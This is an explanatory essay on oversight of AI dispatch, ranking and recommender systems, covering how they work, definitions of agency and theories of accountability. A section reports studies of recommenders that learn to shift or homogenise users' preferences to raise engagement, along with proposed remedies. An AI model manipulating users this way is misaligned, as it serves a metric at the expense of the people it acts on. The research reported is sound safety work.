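# Oversight and accountability for AI used in allocation, ranking and routing

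## How allocation, ranking and routing systems work, and who takes part in their decisions

Allocation, ranking and routing systems are computer programs that divide something scarce among claimants, put items or people in order, or choose the path something takes. Transplant services use them to match kidneys with patients, video sites to pick what plays next, delivery firms to find a courier, and data centres to choose which server handles a request. Many contain machine-learned models and so count as artificial intelligence (AI), though they don't converse and have no persona to question. People set them up to run inside a service, where they produce decisions far faster than anyone could read them, so a person who loses out may find that no person made the decision.

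### From an order to an offer

*Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes how DeepRed, the dispatch software that the American delivery company DoorDash used in 2021, handled a new order. The software first searched for nearby couriers who were free or about to finish a delivery. It also searched for other orders waiting at the same store or on the same block, since one courier might carry two. It then listed possible offers, such as the new order alone to one courier, or the new order together with one of the others to a different courier.

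For each offer, machine-learned models then estimated when the food would be ready, how long the courier would need to reach the store, park, collect the bag and drive to the customer, and how likely the courier was to accept. Some estimates were simple, and parking time at a given store could be just the average over the past month. The couriers who parked there that month therefore had a small part in the decision, as did the kitchen staff whose earlier orders were used to estimate preparation time, the suppliers of traffic and weather data, and the data scientists who judged an average good enough.

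Each possible offer then received a score based on the system's objective, the quantity its builders want to maximize or minimize. DoorDash's objective combined delivery speed with courier efficiency, according to Jin (2020), in *Next-Generation Optimization for Dasher Dispatch at DoorDash*. By 2021 the formula also penalized complicated routes, whose timing is harder to predict. Someone had to decide how much customer waiting time a saved minute of courier time is worth, a judgment that facts about the order can't settle. Other operators could reasonably choose different objectives. *Predict, Reposition, and Allocate* (2025), a research paper on urban food delivery, treats profit, delivery time and environmental sustainability as separate aims.

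The Chinese delivery company Meituan has published a more exact account of how managers turn such a preference into a number. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, describe a target for each objective, which the software takes from past averages for the city and the time of day. The company can then add an offset to any target to suit "the preferences of decision makers". After every round the software measures how far the result fell short of the target and updates the weight on that objective:

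new weight = γ × (shortfall, or zero if there is none) + (1 − γ) × old weight

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight reacts. A larger offset for punctuality produces a larger shortfall, which puts more weight on punctuality in the next round. The network delivers more than 60 million orders a day, so whoever enters the offset redirects a great many orders without looking at any of them.

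A constraint is a limit the system must respect whatever its objective, so it rules out any offer that breaks it, however well the offer scores. DoorDash's constraints in 2020 covered courier availability and routing preferences. Meituan's route planner requires a courier to collect each order before delivering it and never to exceed the courier's capacity. Governments also add constraints. According to the April 2026 edition of the *Notice of Rights for NYC Restaurant Delivery Workers*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a courier in New York City can cap the distance of a trip and rule out particular bridges and tunnels, and the app may not offer trips beyond those settings. Under the city's rule, *Delivery Distance and Route*, the distance is measured from the first pick-up to the last drop-off. City officials and the courier who changed the setting therefore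 both have a part in deciding which trips the app offers.

With scores and constraints in place, the rest is arithmetic. Leave aside orders that travel together, and let x<sub>ij</sub> equal 1 if the software offers order j to courier i, and 0 if it does not. Let s<sub>ij</sub> stand for the score of that pairing. A solver, which is a program for problems of this type, then searches for the pairings that

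maximise Σ s<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>,

with at most one courier per order, at most one order per courier, and every other constraint met. What counts is the total. Say courier A scores 10 for the first order and 9 for the second, while courier B scores 8 and 2. A is the better courier for the first order. Yet sending A to it leaves B with the second, for a total of 12, and the reverse gives 17, so B gets the first order. Take the second order away and A gets the first after all.

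DoorDash ran this calculation several times a minute, region by region, so the boundaries between regions also affected the assignments. It licensed the solver as a cloud service from Gurobi, a software company, after tests in which Gurobi's solver ran on average 34 times as fast as an open-source alternative. FICO, a competitor, presents DoorDash as a user of its own solver, so the supplier may have changed. When engineers compared the new method with the old one, the results matched more than 99% of the time, and Jin attributed the mismatches to situations with several equally good solutions. In those situations, the choice between couriers depended on the inner workings of the solver.

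The software could also hold an order back, because a better-placed courier might soon become free or the food might not be ready. *When to Match* (2026) examines this choice using delivery records from Shanghai. Each minute, the service provider either dispatches the current pool of orders and couriers or waits another minute, which reduces the time left for delivery.

Finally, an offer appears on a courier's phone. In New York, the app must disclose the pick-up address, the estimated time and distance, the pay and the tip before the courier accepts. Earlier decisions help determine these figures. DoorDash has described a separate optimisation that sets extra pay for busy periods, and how often orders are delivered together, across nearly half a million units of place and time. Whoever designs the checkout page also influences the tip. New York City's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers*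 (2026) cites a DCWP estimate that hidden or delayed tip prompts cost workers over $550 million. If the courier declines the offer, the software finds another courier.

Nobody in this chain chose this courier for this order. Data scientists chose the estimation methods, managers backed the project and its aims, Gurobi's programmers wrote a general-purpose tool, officials set limits, and the courier could only accept or decline the order. Experienced dispatchers at Meituan used to assign orders by hand, but the company automated the work in stages, ending with a citywide calculation every 30 seconds. The team that develops Meituan's system has 30 to 40 people, which is at least 1.5 million orders a day per person. Political theorists call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contribute to an outcome the problem of many hands.

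### What allocation, ranking and routing have in common

Courier dispatch is an allocation system, which means it divides something scarce among claimants. On a rainy evening, couriers on motorbikes turn down more offers than usual, so DoorDash may have too few couriers for the orders waiting. The software then has to choose which orders go now and which go later.

A ranking system orders items or people so that those near the top get attention or service first. The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a recommender system, which is a ranking system that orders content for a user. It gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, and a model estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways. According to the documentation X published with its code, a post's final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm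 secrets* dates that release to 20 January 2026. The model is new, but the core arithmetic still follows the formula in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds the products, and sorts the posts from highest total to lowest, which doesn't require a solver.

A routing system sends each vehicle, order, request or data packet along one of several paths. A Meituan courier may carry as many as five orders at the noon peak. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a courier finishes the same orders at 11:50 on one route and 12:05 on another. Their planner builds a route by inserting stops one by one, starting with the order due soonest, then tries to improve it by moving early deliveries later and late ones earlier. Meituan's engineers fitted the planner's objective to routes that couriers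 had taken, so couriers unintentionally influence which routes count as better. The Chinese group Alibaba reports in *Alibaba Vehicle Routing Algorithms Enable Rapid Pick and Delivery* that similar software in several of its subsidiaries has saved more than $50 million a year.

Each of these programs rations something, such as couriers' time or the few posts a person will read. Each also handles so many cases that a single flaw can affect far more people than one person's mistake would. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) use "retail bias" for bias in individual human decisions, which can do serious harm but is limited in scope, time or place, and "wholesale bias" for bias that arises when one automated mechanism handles everyone.

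Outcomes also depend on the other people and items in the pool. Courier A in the example above lost the first order because of a second order that A may not have known about. A post can move down a feed even if its score stays the same, because other posts scored higher. At Meituan, the value of giving two orders to one courier is not the sum of their separate values, and each round of assignments changes where couriers will be in the next. *Data Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* (2025) addresses this last point with reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error. Its dispatching policies balance present efficiency against later performance in a simulation built on Meituan's data.

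### When such a system becomes infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that a thing is infrastructure only in relation to what people do, although in everyday speech the word means pipes, cables and rails. The water system is a working part of making dinner for a cook, a variable in a complex equation for a city planner, and the job itself for a plumber. They drew this lesson from software intended to link about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm. Most of the biologists they interviewed said they liked the system, but most did not sign on, and it became working infrastructure for only a few.

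Several of the features on their list fit dispatch engines and feeds closely. Infrastructure is embedded in other structures, social arrangements and technologies. It extends beyond a single site or event, so many people share it, and it becomes visible when it breaks. Dispatch software is part of an ordering app, a kitchen's routine and a courier's working day, and most diners think about it only when the food arrives cold. Liang and colleagues describe Meituan's delivery network as one of China's most important domestic infrastructures and add that the dispatch system allowed newer Meituan businesses, such as its grocery service, to grow.

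This makes oversight difficult in two ways. First, people seldom complain about a mechanism they do not know exists. A diner who waits an hour is more likely to blame the restaurant or the courier than a weight in a formula. Second, the system's own engineers are cautious about changing it because others depend on it. When DoorDash replaced its solver, Jin's team judged even an ordinary live experiment too risky. They ran the new solver alongside the old one, discarding the new solver's answers and logging the differences until they trusted it. Star's later version of the list, summarised in blay.se's *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016), adds that nobody is really in charge of large, layered infrastructure. That is an overstatement for a dispatch engine, which has an owner, but it better describes the whole arrangement of solver vendor, restaurants, couriers and city rules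 around the engine.

### Accountability, understanding and control

People who call for oversight of these systems may be after accountability, understanding or control, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is a person or an organisation, never the software. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because a company that publishes its code for anyone to read has not submitted to scrutiny by a specific forum. The consequences need only be possible, and they need not be formal penalties. Bovens chose the word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot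 punish anyone but can still secure redress.

Bovens had European public institutions in mind. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply his definition to machine learning, where one must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. These are easy to specify for courier pay in New York. The delivery company is the actor, it must explain in writing how it calculates pay, DCWP takes complaints, and a courier whose rights the company violated may recover money. The city's notice of rights contains no similar duty to explain why an order went to another courier.

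Understanding a system means knowing why it produces the outcomes it does. An engineer may know exactly why courier B got the order without having to explain it to anyone outside the company. Control means being able to change the outcomes. Bovens regards control as broader than accountability because direct orders, laws and financial incentives all influence what people do without requiring them to explain it.

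Control over a system and understanding of it do not always go together in practice. DoorDash's data scientists could change the scoring function, but Weinstein describes interactions so complex that the team relied on simulations and then live experiments to find out what a change would do. A reader of X's published formula has some understanding of the system but no control over it. The two aims do support each other, however. Adensamer and colleagues hold that a person can be held responsible only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand a system's decisions and question them.

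Much of the current debate about overseeing AI concerns agentic systems, which are given a goal and pursue it over many steps, choosing the means and acting with little human intervention. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates them from hand-coded rules and several kinds of learned model because the types differ in their implications for public values such as accountability. Agency comes in degrees, but systems at the two ends of the scale work very differently. An agent told to get dinner delivered would compare restaurants, place an order and perhaps follow up on a late delivery, and an overseer could follow, query or stop that sequence. A dispatch engine repeats one calculation for everybody at once. Most of its individual decisions are small. The consequential choices are in its objective and constraints, and their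 effects show in the pattern over many decisions. Switching the engine off stops the service for everyone who relies on it.

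## When such a system counts as an agent

X's For You feed looks like ordinary software, while an assistant that plans and books a holiday looks like an agent. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish agents from ordinary software. These give different answers for the For You feed, and under one of them the agent is the company instead of the software. The choice between them affects where an overseer looks for the aims behind a ranking.

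### Four matters of degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
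- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, follow up the references and write the text. A more agentic system would do all of this when given the topic. The search engine, the less agentic of the two, is a ranking system and so closely resembles X's feed.

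Chan and colleagues' definitions suggest how X's feed would rate, though they do not rate it themselves. Directness is high, since nobody checks the order of posts before the user sees them. Underspecification is fairly low because, although the model learns from data which posts people engage with, engineers wrote the scoring formula and the software can only order posts. Goal-directedness is moderate, because the sort favours the posts with the highest scores, but the model inside only estimates probabilities. Long-term planning is low, since the formula adds up predicted reactions to each post and has no term for how today's feed will affect the user next month.

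Chan and colleagues argue that a system can run without supervision and still lack agency. They give the example of many factory robots, which run unsupervised but work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

A feed's degree of agency can also change while its appearance stays the same. According to Chan and colleagues, Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning by 2023, and a growing body of research sought to optimize such systems for long-term measures such as engagement. A recommender trained to keep someone watching over many sessions scores higher on long-term planning than one trained to predict the next click, though both show the user a list of videos.

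### Device or agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their goals. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. The paper treats a thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

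Their method turns this into a probability. A device is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by the quantity it optimises. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is some device, and A its probability if the system is some agent. Starting from even odds,

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

The team tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device would choose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, while an agent would head for a balloon, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon,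 when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

X's feed resembles another of their examples, the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Yet describing it by listing its learned weights would take far longer than saying "it wants to win." By the same reasoning, "it shows people posts they will react to" may be the shortest good description of a feed, which would make the feed an agent even though it doesn't plan.

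However, the answer depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues hold that any physical system can be described as a goal-directed agent or as a device, and that the probability assigned to each description reflects the observer's background knowledge. An engineer who can run X's code needs the goal description less than a user who sees only the posts. Because the two could classify the feed differently without either being wrong, the classification is a poor basis for deciding who must answer for the feed.

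The method is also hard to use on a real feed. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are difficult to compute in real-world settings, and that Orseau and colleagues tested theirs only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera instead measure whether a system's behaviour looks more like a near-optimal solution to some goal than like a random choice. They tested this measure on small artificial decision problems, simple games and a fine-tuned language model, but not on a recommender.

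### The adaptation test

If we judge a system only by what it does, we can mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Similarly, during a big news event, the newest posts may happen to be the ones people most want to click, so a feed in date order could put those posts first by luck.

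Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will go left, and that change of policy is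 the evidence of agency.

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat wired to it will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat alone therefore fails the test. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer learns.

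The paper does not apply the thermostat argument to a deployed feed, but the inference is straightforward. Suppose advertisers start paying less to appear beside sensational posts, so that extra clicks lower revenue. A frozen ranking model would go on ranking as before, since neither its inputs nor its weights have changed, but the firm would notice the fall in revenue, test other formulas, reduce the weight on clicks and retrain the model. On this reading, the agent is the organisation together with the pipeline of data collection, training, testing and release that produces the rankings.

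Automatic updating does not always change this result. If the pipeline only retrained the model to predict clicks, the model would predict clicks better but keep losing money. Meituan's dispatch software, which raises the weight on punctuality when deliveries run late, would also behave like the thermostat. If a higher weight began to make deliveries later, the software would keep raising it until someone at Meituan intervened.

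An overseer who examined only the frozen model would miss the part of the arrangement that responds to consequences, which includes the company's revenue figures and experiments, and the managers who act on them. This also fits Bovens's definition of accountability, in which the actor is always a person or an organisation.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test can identify different agents depending on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, the test labels those effects as decisions. An analyst who leaves out the managers' choice of weights could therefore conclude that the ranking itself is the decision and overlook the managers' role.

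### Recommenders that change their users

The case is harder when the pipeline adapts in a way nobody at the company intended. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, but also by making users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training starts to favour changing the users. They call an incentive hidden when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

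The main change tried was an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many copies of a system side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to the settings. The measure of success stays the same.

In one simple early test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected every time. Ordinary learners almost always did. With the outer loop and a large population, learners often cooperated, giving up reward now for reward later. Q-learning, a common method, also failed to defect consistently, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Designers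 therefore can't assume that a system told to maximise immediate reward will ignore later effects.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. Users also became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate and quicker to train. It also made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop changed users more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

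These results show a mechanism but provide little evidence of how large its effect would be on a real platform, because Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users into the simulation and used a tiny neural network as the recommender. Still, anyone who reviewed only the objective would have seen no difference between the two versions. A company that runs rival versions of a feed for several weeks and keeps the one with the best figures is running a similar but slower loop, although the experiments did not cover that case.

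The team also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from changes it has caused. This reduced the bad behaviour in the simple tests to nearly the ordinary level, except in some small populations, where cooperation still reached 20%. It did not work well in the news simulation.

The outer loop is part of the agent under the adaptation test, because it would select different learners if recommendations affected users differently. This complicates the conclusion that the agent is the organisation. The company chose the training method, but the pipeline can end up selecting for changes in users even if no manager chose that aim.

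A recommender can also change its users' preferences without an incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models an algorithm that treats preferences as fixed while its recommendations change them. Kenton and colleagues would call such influence incidental unless the system adapts to how users respond. An earlier proposal tried to remove the incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of their original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that this may fail if the company builds the model from past clicks, as is common. Those clicks already reflect how people react to recommendations, so the recommender's policy can still adapt to how it influences them.

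*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured how a recommender that plans ahead affects simulated users, whose tastes could drift towards whatever they expected to see. Users with certain tastes were designed to be easier to predict, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift others towards those tastes. The study compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. A third version was also rewarded for items that users would have valued with their starting tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

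| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for earlier and random-feed tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by steering users strongly towards one set of tastes. Judged by their original tastes, users got almost no value from what they chose. The short-sighted version moved users in the same direction, but less. The third version got somewhat less engagement but kept users much closer to both baselines. It still did so when the team trained it on a model of users learned from past choices, which is closer to what a company could do.

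Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) attributes part of the difficulty to secrecy, since almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, and adds that even with access it can be hard to establish that a change in a user was harmful. It suggests asking people which preferences they would like to have. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tries to study Amazon's book recommendations from outside the company. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is the effort a user must make to show that their preferences in a category have changed. The researchers could see only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses,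 which limits what any result can establish about the system.

### Whether talk of agency shifts the blame

If a feed counts as an agent, a company might be tempted to blame the feed. Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the people who design these systems and the often exploited workers the systems depend on. Others hold that designers control how software behaves, so calling it an agent only makes it seem more mysterious.

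Chan and colleagues share the worry about hidden labour and responsibility but reject the conclusion that software can't be an agent. They treat agency and responsibility as separate questions, and compare a company that deploys an agentic system to an employer. When an employee causes harm, a court can hold the employer liable for negligent hiring without denying that the employee is an agent. They also argue that people who rule out software agency in advance will fail to notice when they are handing over control. They think blaming individuals is not enough, because economic incentives and company culture influence what developers build.

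The comparison fits Krueger's recommender well. Its developers did not ask for changes in users, but they chose a training method that could produce them, and they could have tested whether it did. Krueger, Maharaj and Carroll also co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, so the argument and much of the evidence for it come from overlapping groups of researchers.

The reply is less convincing as a prediction about how people will behave. Even if agency and responsibility are separate in theory, a spokesperson who says "the algorithm decided" can still escape further questions. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people tended to hold developers, rather than AI robots, morally responsible. This is somewhat reassuring, but the robots were fictional. Kenton's test is a firmer safeguard when the analyst includes the company's decisions, because it then leads back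 to the organisation that adapts the software.

A system can reasonably be called "non-agentic" if it is low on most of the four scales. Even X's feed fits this description only loosely, because its impact is direct and it has a score to maximise. A non-agentic system can still be under optimisation pressure. People choose a feed's objective, retrain its model and keep the versions that perform best, all of which can push the feed towards results that nobody asked for. The label can also become inaccurate when engineers change the training method, even if the objective and the page users see stay the same.

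## Who must answer when many people and firms contributed

Suppose a delivery app offers a courier no work for a whole evening. The engineers, managers, software suppliers and city officials behind the app all had some part in this, and each can truthfully say that they did not choose it. A sceptic might conclude that nobody is answerable:

1. A person or organisation is answerable for an outcome only if they knew of it and could have changed it.
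2. In a large allocation, ranking or routing system, nobody both knew of the outcome and could have changed it.
3. So nobody is answerable for the outcome.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor for the view that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control at once. They add that no single actor in an AI supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. If both claims are right, no single actor can coherently be held accountable for the whole system.

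The sceptic's argument depends largely on what "the outcome" means. If it means that one courier sat idle on one evening, the fact that nobody at the company knew this would happen is a weak excuse. A factory owner who leaves a machine unguarded has to answer for an injury even without knowing which worker it would injure. If "the outcome" means a pattern, such as couriers in one district regularly getting fewer offers, it is more reasonable to require knowledge and control before holding anyone responsible. But the company's staff could often find such a pattern in their own records and change the scoring formula, so the sceptic has to show that nobody could have known of the pattern or changed it.

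### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) named four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She started from the idea that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues revised the barriers for machine learning in 2022.

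When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. No one person in a company makes every development decision, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds the people who collect data, define the task, choose a type of model and pick the best version. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained, which many people had already helped to build. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

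Calling an error a bug makes it hard to see who was at fault, because it suggests that such errors are a natural hazard of software. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, since every statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, as its developers promised. The developers can then dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. A delivery company could similarly say, correctly, that an average parking time will always be wrong for some couriers, but someone still decided that the average was good enough.

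People who blame the computer overlook the people who built and used it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. In machine learning, developers can also blame chance. The order of a model's training examples can change how well it detects tumours, so a developer can blame randomness for a missed tumour, even though people chose which trained version to release.

Ownership without liability means suppliers claim strong property rights in their software but deny responsibility for harm in their terms of use. According to Cooper and colleagues, suppliers now also cite trade secrets when they refuse independent auditors. Some manufacturers blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

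These barriers may leave an injured person with nobody to answer, even if someone knew of the problem or could have acted. A supplier that refuses an audit, for example, may know a great deal about its system. People can also lower the barriers. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination by models as a fault they had to correct, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable result of machine learning. Professional expectations can therefore change, but the example does not show that companies answered for discrimination more often as a result.

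### Supply chains and the accountability horizon

The claim that nobody had both knowledge and control is more convincing when several firms run parts of the same system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that software now often depends on several organisations, each of which keeps control of the part it provides as an online service. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which gets readings from thermometers that others own.

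The firms involved can differ from one case to the next. If one company's software detects a face in a video, it may send the image to a second company's recognition service, which may alert a third. If it detects no face, the other two have no part in the outcome. So an investigator may not know which firms took part until afterwards.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see who contributes or how. A firm usually knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. The supplier of a model may not know what its customers use it for, and the customers may not know how the supplier trained and tested it. So in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model's development and its use to assess the risks reliably.

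Part of this ignorance results from choices. Suppliers write contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use their services but reserve the right to change or withdraw those services. Many also describe themselves in contracts as data processors, which under European Union (EU) law act only on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties. Some do this even when they use the customer's data to improve their own products. Suppliers could learn more by checking customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, though Cobbe and colleagues warn that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

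Contributors also differ in how much they influence the outcome. A delivery company could probably change its server host without affecting which courier gets an order, but changing its scoring formula would affect that. DoorDash licensed its solver but wrote the objective and constraints itself, so it could easily see the most important choices. A hospital or council that buys a ready-made scoring tool may know far less about how the tool weighs its cases. The sceptic therefore has a stronger case when the operator bought the system rather than built it.

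Researchers have begun to map these chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 providers of large general-purpose models and used automated web searches to collect over 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships the documents described, such as one company supplying another with computing power. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the team removed those that appeared rarely.

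This gives a forum a starting point for its questions, but the map is densest around the large model providers and omits private deals. It could easily leave out the firm that sells travel-time estimates to a courier company. A recorded link shows that two organisations have a relationship, but not whether that relationship affected a particular ranking.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses AI may not know of a risk. Its suppliers may keep the information confidential, the suppliers may not know of the risk either, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products interact. The paper is mainly about agentic systems, but these reasons apply equally to a ranking tool bought from a supplier. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated user primarily responsible while giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability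 to prevent harm. Microsoft, a major supplier in such chains, funded the research.

### Accountability sinks

Even within one organisation, a complaint may never reach anyone who can act on it. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Davies describes accountability sinks, in which an organisation hands decisions to a rule book or standard procedure, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find no room ready, and the clerk can offer only a voucher. The guest has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done. According to Davies, a sink works only if it keeps affected people's feedback from changing how the system operates.

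Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. In a delivery company, a support worker who can only apologise for a lack of orders would not be accountable for it, but the managers who set the objective would be.

Davies's rule is stricter than the sceptic's because it doesn't depend on what a person knew. An executive who could rehire the cleaners is accountable under it even if they never read complaints. Under the sceptic's rule, that executive could escape accountability by staying ignorant, which gives people in charge a reason not to look for problems.

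Under Davies's rule, a company that gives up its power to change decisions remains accountable for giving it up, which closes what seems to be a loophole in the rule. For example, if a company signs a contract that forbids it to alter a ranking model it has bought, it is accountable for signing, because it could have refused, and for any later choice to renew the contract.

Some organisations create accountability sinks on purpose. For example, a supplier may deny responsibility in its contract while keeping full control of the service, so that complaints go no further than its customers. Other sinks form unintentionally. 250bpm's *Accountability Sinks* describes a couple who agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it is not their turn.

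An objective can have a similar effect in a large organisation. A Working Library recounts Davies's example of Fox News, which repeatedly spread false stories about an election. Staff understood they had to keep audience numbers up, and later decisions followed from that, though nobody seems to have explicitly decided to lie about voting machines. Similarly, a recommender's objective of maximising watch time determines thousands of later choices that nobody makes individually.

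Whether a sink was deliberate affects what its owner has to answer for. Someone who built one on purpose can be held responsible for building it, and contracts or internal messages may provide evidence. If it grew by accident, perhaps nobody was at fault at the start, but a manager who learns that complaints lead to no action, has the power to fix this and does nothing is then at fault.

### When no available actor can answer

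*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, a condition it calls constitutive unaccountability. It treats being accountable as a status, like being a company director, that an institution must give to someone capable of filling the role. If nobody in the arrangement can fill the accountable role, a regulator or court has nobody to question.

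The researchers searched one database in March 2026 and found 472 results. After screening these and following citations, they selected 15 papers. They also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a combined social and technical one. They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a diagnostic question.

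The interviews revealed two conditions that did not appear in the papers. Some practitioners don't know that standards for their work exist, and some say that nobody can punish an AI system, without giving a legal or philosophical reason. Stories that present AI as too complex to govern appeared in 27 coded passages from the papers but only four from the interviews. These figures do not show how common such stories are. The researchers collected the interviews for a broader project, so they did not design the questions to cover every condition.

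Despite its title, *No One to Blame*, by Nguyen and colleagues, says that accountability is unachievable only while the existing arrangement stays the same. Some conditions need only ordinary measures, such as a clear division of responsibility inside a company. Others need new laws, or penalties larger than the profit from breaking the rules. No measure can make software feel remorse, but lawmakers can still make a person or company liable for what the software does.

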